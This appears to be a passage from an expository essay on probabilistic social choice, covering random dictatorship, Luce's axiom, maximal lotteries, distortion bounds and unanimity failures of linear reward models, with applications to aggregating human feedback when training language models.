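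The argument depends on the group's probabilities coming from a lottery over rankings. Sanver and Selçuk (2007), in *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation*, drop that requirement and require only that the two options in every pair each get a weight and that these weights satisfy a mild form of transitivity. Many more rules then qualify, including one that splits the weight evenly on every pair people disagree about, however many options there are.

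### From pairs to larger menus

If all voters have equal weight, additive power means that the group ranks x above y with probability equal to x's share of the vote. This doesn't settle what the group should do with three or more options. In 1986, Pattanaik and Peleg, in *Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules*, extended the analysis to larger menus. Instead of a lottery over rankings, they assume only a lottery for each menu, and they require three things:

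- **Independence.** The lottery on a menu depends only on how individuals rank the options on that menu.
- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers x to y and x is available, the group never chooses y.
- **Regularity.** Adding options never raises the chance of an option already there.

If there are at least four options in all and voters have strict rankings, every such rule is a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal weights, on every menu except the one containing all the options.

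The exception can arise when three voters have A, B and C as their respective favourites and all rank D second. With equal weights, random dictatorship gives each option on any three-option menu a probability of 1/3. Regularity therefore allows each option a probability of up to 1/3 on the full menu, so the group could choose each with probability 1/4, including D, which is nobody's favourite.

This exception disappears when there are at least two more options than voters, because at least two options are then nobody's favourite. If we remove one of them, the other has zero probability on the smaller menu, so by regularity it also has zero probability on the full menu. By the same comparison, the probability of each voter's favourite is at most the total weight of its supporters. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, each favourite's probability equals that weight.

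Pattanaik and Peleg do not call this an impossibility result, because random dictatorship is not obviously undesirable in the way ordinary dictatorship is. That seems right for the 55–45 profile, where random dictatorship gives each side a chance proportional to its size. It is less attractive for a committee that agrees on a second choice, and the theorem shows that a lottery that regularly favored such a compromise must violate one of the three conditions.

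### Luce's axiom and a single dictator

Pattanaik also studied what happens if the group has to satisfy Luce's axiom. Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, allow individuals to choose probabilistically too. Each person's choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity, and the group's must do the same. There are two further conditions:

- the group's probability of choosing x over y depends only on the individuals' probabilities of choosing x over y;
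- if everybody chooses x over y with probability at least t, the group does too, for every t between 0 and 1.

Pattanaik and Barrett prove that with three or more options, the group's choice probabilities must equal the same individual's on every menu, whatever anyone else wants. This is much worse than random dictatorship, because the same person decides every time.

The proof has three main steps.

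1. If everybody always chooses y over z, the group does too. Regularity then implies that the group chooses x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y. With profiles like this, one can show that the same formula converts individual probabilities into group probabilities for every pair, and that the group never becomes less likely to choose an option because individuals have become more likely to.
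2. Find the smallest set of people who can keep the group at 50–50 between x and y by being at 50–50 themselves while everyone else always chooses y. Pick one member, h, and a third option, z. A suitable profile shows that h can do this alone.
3. Similar profiles extend the result from 50–50 to every other probability. The group's choices on pairs are then always the same as h's, and the choices on larger menus follow.

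In the second step's profile, everyone in the set, including h, is equally likely to choose x or y. Person h is also equally likely to choose z or y, but always chooses z over x. The other members of the set are equally likely to choose x or z, but always choose y over z. Everyone outside the set always chooses y over z and z over x.

We assume the group is at 50–50 between x and y. It must choose z over x more than half the time, because only the other members are now at 50–50 on that pair, and they are too few to keep the group at 50–50. Luce's axiom and regularity then require the group to choose z over y at least half the time, although h is the only person who ever chooses z over y.

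Each of these steps uses people who make some choices with probability 0 or 1 and are undecided about others. Such people exist, and one might be torn between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, still be torn if the Oslo trip came with €10 of spending money, and yet always prefer Oslo with the €10 to Oslo without it.

However, they fit Luce's axiom only in its original form, which does not apply the product rule to menus where one option is never chosen over another. If the rule applied to every menu, plain Oslo would have no chance on the menu of three, because it always loses to Oslo with the money. Rome would then have no chance either, because the traveller is equally likely to choose Rome or plain Oslo when offered just those two. But the traveller is also equally likely to choose Rome or Oslo with the money, so the rule would also require Rome to have a chance of 1/2.

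### Averaging weights when every choice is possible

If all choice probabilities are positive, a person who is 50–50 between x and y and between x and z must also be 50–50 between y and z. The profiles in the proof then cannot occur, and the theorem is false.

To show this, suppose person i has Luce weights v<sub>i</sub>(x), and give each person an exponent c<sub>i</sub>, where the exponents are positive and add up to 1. Let the group's weight for an option be the weighted geometric average

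v(x) = v<sub>1</sub>(x)<sup>c<sub>1</sub></sup> × v<sub>2</sub>(x)<sup>c<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × v<sub>n</sub>(x)<sup>c<sub>n</sub></sup>,

and let the group choose by Luce's ratio formula. Luce's axiom holds automatically. So does regularity, since adding an option raises the total weight and therefore lowers everyone else's share. The group's odds of x over y are

v(x)/v(y) = [v<sub>1</sub>(x)/v<sub>1</sub>(y)]<sup>c<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × [v<sub>n</sub>(x)/v<sub>n</sub>(y)]<sup>c<sub>n</sub></sup>.

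These depend only on the individuals' odds for the same two options, so the independence condition holds. An average of odds that are all at least r is also at least r, so unanimity holds too. All four conditions therefore hold, and with two or more people there is no dictator.

For two equally large groups with weights (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9), the geometric averages are √16 = 4, √9 = 3 and √9 = 3. The population chooses A with probability 0.4 from the full menu and 4/7, or 0.571, when C is removed. The odds of A over B are 4 to 3 in both cases, whereas they fell from 1.64 to 1.15 under a simple average of the two groups' probabilities.

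Psychologists and mathematicians have studied this rule as a way to describe an average person. Aczel, Maksa and colleagues (1997), in *Consistent aggregation of scale families of selection probabilities*, characterised Luce's model by the way its weights and probabilities can be combined. Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues (1999), in *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, extended the work to options with two measured qualities, such as tones that differ in loudness and duration. They show that averaging the weights and then computing the group's probabilities gives the same answer as averaging the individuals' probabilities geometrically and rescaling them to add up to 1. They assume that no weight is zero, because a single zero would make the group's weight zero.

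In principle, then, a Luce-consistent group does not need a dictator, but geometric averaging has some serious drawbacks. It preserves agreement about pairs but not about larger menus. If one person's weights on A, B and C are (8, 1, 1) and another's are (1, 8, 1), each chooses C 10% of the time, but the group chooses it 15% of the time under geometric averaging. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a stronger unanimity condition that would forbid this. The condition requires the group's probabilities on a menu to satisfy every linear constraint that all the individuals' probabilities satisfy. A simple average of those probabilities always meets the condition, but it violates Luce's axiom.

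The average also depends heavily on probabilities that are almost zero. Suppose each voter in the 55–45 profile has weights of 10,000, 100 and 1 for first, second and third place. The geometric average over all 100 voters then gives B a probability of 0.83 and A a probability of 0.16. If the first weight is raised to 10<sup>20</sup>, A's probability becomes 0.89. Each voter's actual ranking has a probability of about 98% under the first set of weights and about 99% under the second, so 100 ballots are too few to tell which set is right. A voter who is nearly certain has more influence than one who is only fairly sure, so the rule in effect compares the strength of different people's preferences, a comparison Arrow thought meaningless.

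Fitting a mixture model and averaging the groups' weights does not avoid this, because mixtures that fit the population equally well can give A different chances. For the (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9) population, three such mixtures, with first groups of 40%, 50% and 59%, give A a chance of 46%, 40% and 35%. At the two ends of the range that fits, A's chance approaches 100% and 0%. A simple average gives A 45% for all of them, because it depends only on what the population does.

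### When the group knows only the pairwise votes

Random dictatorship requires voters' rankings, or at least their favourites on each menu, but many data sets contain only the share of people who prefer one option to another, for each pair. In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) asks what lotteries a group should use when it has only these shares. He assumes that the group chooses each of two options with probability equal to its vote share, as it would under random dictatorship, and looks for sensible lotteries over larger menus.

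The difficulty is that different populations can produce identical votes:

| Population | Rankings | Every pairwise vote | Random dictatorship from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | half A over B over C, half C over B over A | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Second | half A over C over B, half B over C over A | 50–50 | A 50%, B 50% |

Pairwise votes alone don't determine whether B should have no chance or an even chance, because both answers are consistent with a random utility model. Sprumont proves that several ways of choosing between such answers always produce a random utility model and treat all options alike. One is to average over the possible populations.

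We might also want the lottery for two merged electorates to be the average of their separate lotteries, weighted by size. But the table shows that a rule of this kind cannot do this if it also gives probability 1 to any option that everybody ranks first. Each population consists of two unanimous halves, so averaging would give the two populations different lotteries, although their pairwise votes are identical.

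A second impossibility is that, with four or more options, no rule based on pairwise votes can satisfy regularity and also make the lottery on a menu depend only on the votes between the options on that menu. Suppose A, B and C all tie with each other, and D gets 90% of the vote against B and against C but only 40% against A. On the full menu, regularity limits B and C to the 10% they each get against D, and D to the 40% it gets against A, so A must have at least 40%. By regularity, A must also have at least 40% on the menu of A, B and C. The same argument applies to B if D loses to B instead of A, and to C if D loses to C. The votes between A, B and C are the same in all three cases, so the lottery on that menu must give each of them at least 40%, for an impossible total of at least 120%.

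Random dictatorship avoids the contradiction because it doesn't rely on pairwise votes. The three populations have different favourites among A, B and C, even though their votes on those pairs are the same.

The problem also disappears if voters' preferences have enough structure. Suppose the options lie on a line and, on each side of their favourite, voters prefer the options closer to it. Then everyone who prefers the leftmost option to its neighbour has the leftmost option as their favourite, so the vote between the two gives the number of voters who rank it first. The votes between other neighbours give the first-choice counts for the remaining options. Sprumont shows that for a wider class of preferences, the pairwise votes determine a unique random utility model.

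The 55–45 profile belongs to this class, with B between A and C. We can infer from its pairwise votes that 55% of voters rank A first and none rank C first, so the remaining 45% must rank B first.

### Three lotteries for the 55–45 profile

Two other lotteries use only pairwise votes. One of them, *proportional Borda*, chooses each option with probability proportional to its Borda points. In the 55–45 profile the points are 110, 145 and 45 out of 300, so the probabilities are 0.37, 0.48 and 0.15.

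A *maximal lottery* is the probabilistic counterpart of a Condorcet winner. If one option is drawn from it and another from any other lottery, the expected majority margin of the first over the second is never negative. In the 55–45 profile, the maximal lottery chooses A with certainty because A wins both of its pairwise votes.

At least one maximal lottery always exists. Finding one is equivalent to finding the best strategy in a two-player game such as rock–paper–scissors, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has a best strategy. Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 30. Each option's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6. Against C, for example, A loses by 30 points a third of the time and B wins by 20 points half the time, so the lottery breaks even.

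| | Random dictatorship | Proportional Borda | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of A, B and C | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.37, 0.48, 0.15 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chances of A and B without C | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| Needs only pairwise votes | no | yes | yes |
| Never chooses an option that everybody ranks below another | yes | no | yes |
| Always satisfies regularity | yes | no | no |
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | no | no | yes |
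| Always satisfies Luce's axiom | no | no | no |

Proportional Borda seems the hardest to defend. It chooses C 15% of the time, although all 100 voters prefer B to C, and adding C to the menu raises B's chance from 45% to 48%. With *m* options, even a unanimous favourite has a chance of only 2/*m*, or 2% with 100 options. But unlike electing the Borda winner, it gives voters no reason to lie, because each ballot adds a fixed amount to the chances of the options in first and second place.

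Maximal lotteries satisfy both independence and unanimity, so by Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem they must violate regularity. The violation can be large. In the example with the cycle, B has no chance against A alone but a chance of 1/2 once C is available. Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries still satisfy a weaker form of consistency between menus. For instance, a maximal lottery remains maximal when an option with zero probability is removed.

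Their main argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem based on two conditions. The first is that if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when combined. The second is that adding variants of an option shouldn't affect the chances of the other options, and the variants should share that option's chance in the proportions the group would use if choosing only among them. Only maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions, and no rule without randomness does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of the population to finite numbers of voters, and shows that it requires an unlimited supply of possible options.

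Random dictatorship fails the second condition. If A's 55 supporters ranked C above B, a majority would prefer C to B, but random dictatorship would still never choose C, because only the voters who rank A last affect how it divides the remaining 45% of the probability.

Near a tie, a small change in votes can also change a maximal lottery sharply. If six of A's supporters switched to ranking B over A over C, the maximal lottery would go from choosing A for certain to choosing B for certain, while random dictatorship would lower A's chance only from 55% to 49%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses these lotteries to rank AI models from users' votes. Because of this sensitivity, it proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible user populations.

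Some AI researchers want to train language models towards a maximal lottery instead of a Borda winner, an approach that Halpern and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a population in which three people rank B over R over G and two rank R over G over B, much like the 55–45 profile. Standard training chose R with probability close to 1, while a method based on maximal lotteries chose B, the majority's favourite, with probability close to 1.

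Whether people would accept a lottery depends on the decision. Brandl and colleagues expect that drawing lots for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but think a small group might welcome a lottery to decide where to hold its next meeting. They note that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, while random dictatorship randomises in almost every election.

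For repeated decisions, one can also read the probabilities as shares of time or money. If the 100 voters in the 55–45 profile chose where to eat lunch every day, they would go to B on about 45 days in 100 under random dictatorship and to A every day under the maximal lottery.

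## Judging the result by unanimity and total welfare

A group may also judge a choice by how much its members gain from it in total. When members disagree, the option with the higher fitted score can be worse for them on average, even though the model treats these scores as utilities.

### A narrow win for the worse option

Suppose 68% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 32% prefer B to A by 4 units. Everybody answers by the Bradley–Terry rule, so A's supporters choose A with probability 0.731 and B's supporters choose A with probability 0.018. A's share of all the comparisons is

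0.68 × 0.731 + 0.32 × 0.018 = 0.503.

The average gain from choosing A instead of B is 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 4 = −0.6 units, so B is better on average. But A wins 50.3% of comparisons, so with only these two options, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose A.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. The first unit of preference raises the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 73%, and the next three raise it only to 98%. B's supporters care four times as much as A's, but each of them moves the vote only about twice as far from an even split. So A wins the vote whenever its supporters make up more than 67.6% of the population, even though B is better on average until that share reaches 80%.

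Any other nonlinear link between the utility gap and the answer causes the same problem. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the vote share then can't reliably identify the better option even when there are only two. Suppose some people prefer A by one gap and the rest prefer B by a gap of a different size, and the gaps' effects on the vote are not proportional to their sizes. If the two groups are mixed so that the vote is tied, the average gain is not zero, but a population of indifferent people would produce the same tie. With a linear link, each person would move the vote in proportion to their gap, so the vote share would reveal the average gain.

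Collecting more answers doesn't help. A would also win 50.3% of comparisons if everybody preferred it by 0.0115 units, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives this same gap for both populations.

Noisier answers would improve the result. If every gap had half as much influence on people's answers, the curve would be straighter over the relevant range, and A's share would fall to 46.1%, so B would win. If people never chose the option they liked less, A would win with 68%.

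### Adding up utilities

The calculation assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everybody. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) defend adding utilities with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if the preferences of a group and its members over uncertain prospects all satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

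The theorem does not determine the weights, and they can decide the result. If a unit for one of B's supporters counts for less than 0.53 of a unit for one of A's, A becomes the better option.

Arrow's objection was that there is no meaningful way to set such weights. The Bradley–Terry model puts everyone's utilities on a scale where a gap of 1 always means choosing the preferred option 73% of the time. This scale measures how consistently a person answers, not how much the person gains. A shopper may always pick the same brand of salt and hardly care about it, while a tired patient may give inconsistent answers about a treatment that matters a great deal. Arrow seems right at least that choices alone can't justify comparing people's gains, so anyone who adds up fitted utilities has made an ethical assumption that the data can't test.

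### Distortion

Those who accept the assumption can measure how much utility a rule may lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total utility the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always chooses an option with the highest total utility, while a rule with a distortion of 2 may lose as much as half of the achievable total.

The ratio needs a zero point and a common scale. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utility for each option lies between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses x over y with probability

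1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(u(x) − u(y))</sup>),

where u(x) and u(y) are the person's utilities. The parameter β sets the amount of noise, and a larger β means less of it. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, but it works like the inverse of one, since a higher temperature normally means more randomness.

The 68–32 example fits this model with β = 4. A's supporters value A at 0.25 and B at 0, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 0.17 for A and 0.32 for B, so choosing B would give 1.88 times as much total welfare as choosing A.

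With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of maximal lotteries, which never lose to another lottery on average, is

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

or about β/2 when β is large. The distortion of the Borda winner, which a Bradley–Terry fit with free scores also puts first, is at most the square of this.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries | Borda winner, at most |
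|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's exact worst-case figure is unknown, but for large β it lies between roughly β and β²/4. Borda's worst case is therefore at least about twice as bad as that of maximal lotteries.

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Let L be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β. Because the curve flattens, the chance that a person chooses x over y exceeds 1/2 by at most

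β × (L u(x) − ℓ u(y)).

This bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for the population's averages. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option. So L times the lottery's average utility is at least ℓ times the best option's, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above. A Borda winner may lose to the best option head to head, so the proof for Borda has to go through the other options and use the bound twice, which squares the factor.

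No rule can guarantee less than L/ℓ for every number of options if each person answers only one comparison. Suppose β = 4, 9.4% of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0, and everybody else values that option at 0 and the others at 0.05. Every pairwise vote is then a tie, so a rule can only guess which option is special. The special option is worth about 2.07 times as much on average as any other, and with many options a guess will almost always miss it.

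If each person answers several comparisons, a rule might find the special option by using information about which answers come from the same person. But the lower bound still applies to Borda, maximal lotteries and any other rule that picks an option with probability at most 1/*m* when that option loses all its pairwise votes, where *m* is the number of options.

Rankings without noise contain no information about the strength of preferences. In the 55–45 profile, either winner could therefore be arbitrarily worse than the other, although tossing a coin between them would guarantee half of the best total. Earlier research with noiseless answers found that the unavoidable distortion grows with the number of options, *m*, at least as fast as √*m*, even when lotteries are allowed and utilities are normalised. The bounds of Gölz and colleagues don't depend on *m*, because noisy answers contain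 some information about strength.

These bounds are for the worst case, so a rule may do much better on real preferences. To use them, a group also has to know β and assume it is the same for everybody, which ordinary voting data can't establish.

Gölz and colleagues developed the bounds for language models. Developers usually keep a trained model close to an earlier version, so the best answer may be practically out of reach. Suppose most people value answer C at 1, answer A slightly and answer B not at all, while a tiny minority values only B, and suppose most comparisons involve C. B can then win more often against C than A does, because the minority firmly prefers B to C, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores B above A. If the model can hardly ever produce C, training makes it produce B, which benefits almost nobody. In such cases the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with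 β. A maximal lottery over the models that the developer allows keeps the same guarantee as before.

### When scores depend on shared features

Respecting every unanimous preference is a much weaker standard than maximizing total welfare, and it doesn't require comparing utilities between people. A fitted Bradley–Terry model meets this standard as long as each option's score is a free parameter.

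Free scores are impractical when there are too many options to compare. A company training a language model can't collect votes on every possible answer, so its reward model computes each score from features, numbers that a neural network derives from the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting the model means choosing the weights.

Ge and colleagues study this version and assume that each voter also ranks options by a weighted sum of the same features, using their own weights. They prove that the fitted ranking can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry fit and almost any other method that minimises a convex penalty on disagreements with the voters, even when the method has every voter's complete ranking.

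Their construction starts with three options that a majority and a minority rank in opposite orders. It then adds a near-copy of each, placing one so that everybody slightly prefers it to the original. In this version, there are six options with two features. Two thirds of the voters put weights of 1 and 4 on the two features, and rank the options A, A′, B, B′, C′, C from best to worst. The other third put weights of −1 and 0 on them, and rank the options C′, C, B′, B, A′, A.

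| Option | First feature | Second feature | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Every voter prefers C′ to C, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.42 and 0.09, which put C above C′. The fit also breaks the majority's ranking, which these features could reproduce exactly. (The published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out. It is easy to correct, and the weights used here work.)

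The A, B and C pairs differ from one another mainly in the first feature, and the majority's preference for more of it outweighs the minority's preference for less. Everyone prefers C′ to C, even though C′ has slightly less of this feature. But the features of C and C′ differ so little that changing the weights to satisfy this preference would barely improve the fit, and it would make several other comparisons fit worse.

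*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares fitting the weights to spending a limited budget. When voters disagree, large weights raise the loss because the model then predicts disputed pairs with high confidence. The fit therefore puts its weight on the directions in which options differ most often or by the largest amount.

Complete agreement is rare in a large population, but Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. With only two or three principles, agreement is common, so an answer could be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still receive the higher score.

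### Ways to restore unanimity

Using a more flexible formula for the score doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial in the features, whatever its maximum degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on the size of its parameters. In both cases, three voters and two features are enough to construct an example, although a more flexible formula requires an example with more options.

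More detailed features also have a limit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates this with a majority cycle among three answers, in which the winner of each pairwise vote gets two thirds of the vote. Two answers that the features can't distinguish must get the same score, but if the features can distinguish all three, no set of scores fits the cycle. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce one kind of error and increase another. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best overall fit.

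However, the second kind of error is not a good reason to prefer coarse features. In the example, the best fit gives all three answers equal scores in both cases and is equally poor. More generally, if richer features include all the information in the coarse ones, a flexible enough formula can ignore the extra detail, so with unlimited data the best fit can't get worse. A worse result in practice more likely comes from limited data or imperfect training.

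Hollender and Kraiczy give a condition on the data under which a weighted-sum score respects every unanimous preference, including those between options that nobody has compared. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two options' features. The result holds if these differences cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. At least two voters must also have different directions, and the penalty must be convex and satisfy a few mild conditions, as the Bradley–Terry penalty does.

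An analyst can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. In the six-option example, this alone puts C′ above C. Covering all directions evenly is harder, and Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons. They have not proved that such reweighting works on an ordinary finite data set. Even in the ideal case, the fit can contradict the majority's ranking, though they doubt that this is a defect. If the population has two camps, following the majority means switching from one camp's weights to the other's as soon as a few voters change which camp is larger, and a compromise may be better.

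Another approach imposes the conditions directly. Ge and colleagues propose a version of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most pairwise majority wins. This satisfies unanimity and follows the majority's ranking whenever the features allow it. The unanimity requirement has to be explicit because, as Ge and colleagues prove, a rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote can't guarantee unanimity when scores are weighted sums. Even Kemeny's rule violates unanimity when restricted to the rankings that such scores can produce.

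Nasipuri and colleagues use linear programming to find a separate correction to each option's score, making the total correction as small as possible while putting every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, they first drop enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. The corrected scores always respect unanimity, put any Condorcet winner first, and follow the majority's ranking if there is one.

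If the margin is small enough, no correction is needed exactly when a single set of weights puts all the required pairs in order. No such weights exist if the required differences in features can cancel out. For example, suppose three options have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, and the middle option should rank above both others. The differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, which add up to zero, so no weight can favour the middle option in both comparisons. If the number of options exceeds the number of features by at most one, and the features are not specially aligned, some set of weights always works.

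A correction for one option doesn't help score a new one, so Nasipuri and colleagues also use a second program that penalises pairs that the weights alone rank in the wrong order. They tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 groups, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a preference.

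| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 s |
| Penalty for wrong pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 s |
| Bradley–Terry with features | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 s |

The Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. However, the comparison favours the linear programs because they are fitted directly to the majority's order, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to vote shares. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting, so a low count doesn't show that a method with 768 adjustable weights would order new statements well.

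They also simulated 11 voters and 50 options with 25 features, in 20 runs for each level of disagreement. The version with the penalty again reversed the fewest preferences, and its lead over Bradley–Terry widened as the voters disagreed more.

These methods fix violations of unanimity and majority rule, but they don't increase total welfare. In the six-option example, the majority's weights satisfy all the constraints, so both methods adopt the majority's full ranking and the other third of the voters have no influence. In the 68–32 example, both methods would choose A.

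### What a second question reveals

Better information about the voters can help with welfare. For example, suppose two populations are choosing among A, B and D. In the first, everybody is indifferent. In the second, half the people have utilities of 4 for A, 2 for D and 0 for B, and the other half have 0 for A, 2 for D and 4 for B. Everybody answers by Luce's rule, with these utilities as scores.

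| | Everybody indifferent | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairwise vote | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Share choosing D from all three | 33% | 12% |
| Same side in "A or D?" and "D or B?" | 50% | 79% |

If each person answers one pairwise question, the two populations produce identical data. All three options also have the same average utility in each population, so a group that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one over another. But a group that wants to protect its worst-off members would choose D in the second population, because D gives everyone 2 units while A and B each give half the people nothing.

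Asking each person to choose between A and D, and then between D and B, reveals the split. Someone who chooses A and then D sides with A both times, and someone who chooses D and then B sides with B both times. Indifferent people side with the same option both times in half of cases, but members of the opposed halves do so in 79%. A single choice from all three options also reveals the split, because D is nobody's favourite in the second population.

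Halpern and colleagues report more general results of both kinds. Groups led by Keertana Chidambaram and Luise Ge studied voters who value options by a weighted sum of features. One comparison per person can't show which of two options a more egalitarian standard favours, but under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. Chidambaram's group assumed that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Ge's assumed that people always choose the option they prefer. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and three co-authors showed that, under similar conditions, choosing the best of three options instead of the better of two also identifies nearly everything.

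The positive results depend on asking about several pairs and on assumptions about how a person's utilities for different options are related. Suppose each person in the 68–32 population answers "A or B?" twice, with fresh noise each time. About 36% choose A both times, 36% choose B both times, and 28% change their answer. If everybody were nearly indifferent, about half would change it, so the answers show that most people have fairly strong views. But the answers don't determine the average gain, because they reveal only the average chance of choosing A and the average square of that chance, and populations with different average gains can agree on both.

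To use this information, an analyst must know which answers came from the same person, and many anonymous data sets don't record that. Response times can provide another clue to the strength of a preference. None of these methods shows how to compare one person's units with another's, so the group must still decide how much weight to give each person's gains before adding them up. Standards that multiply utilities, which favour more equal outcomes, also need a zero point for each person, which choices can't supply because they reveal only differences in utility.
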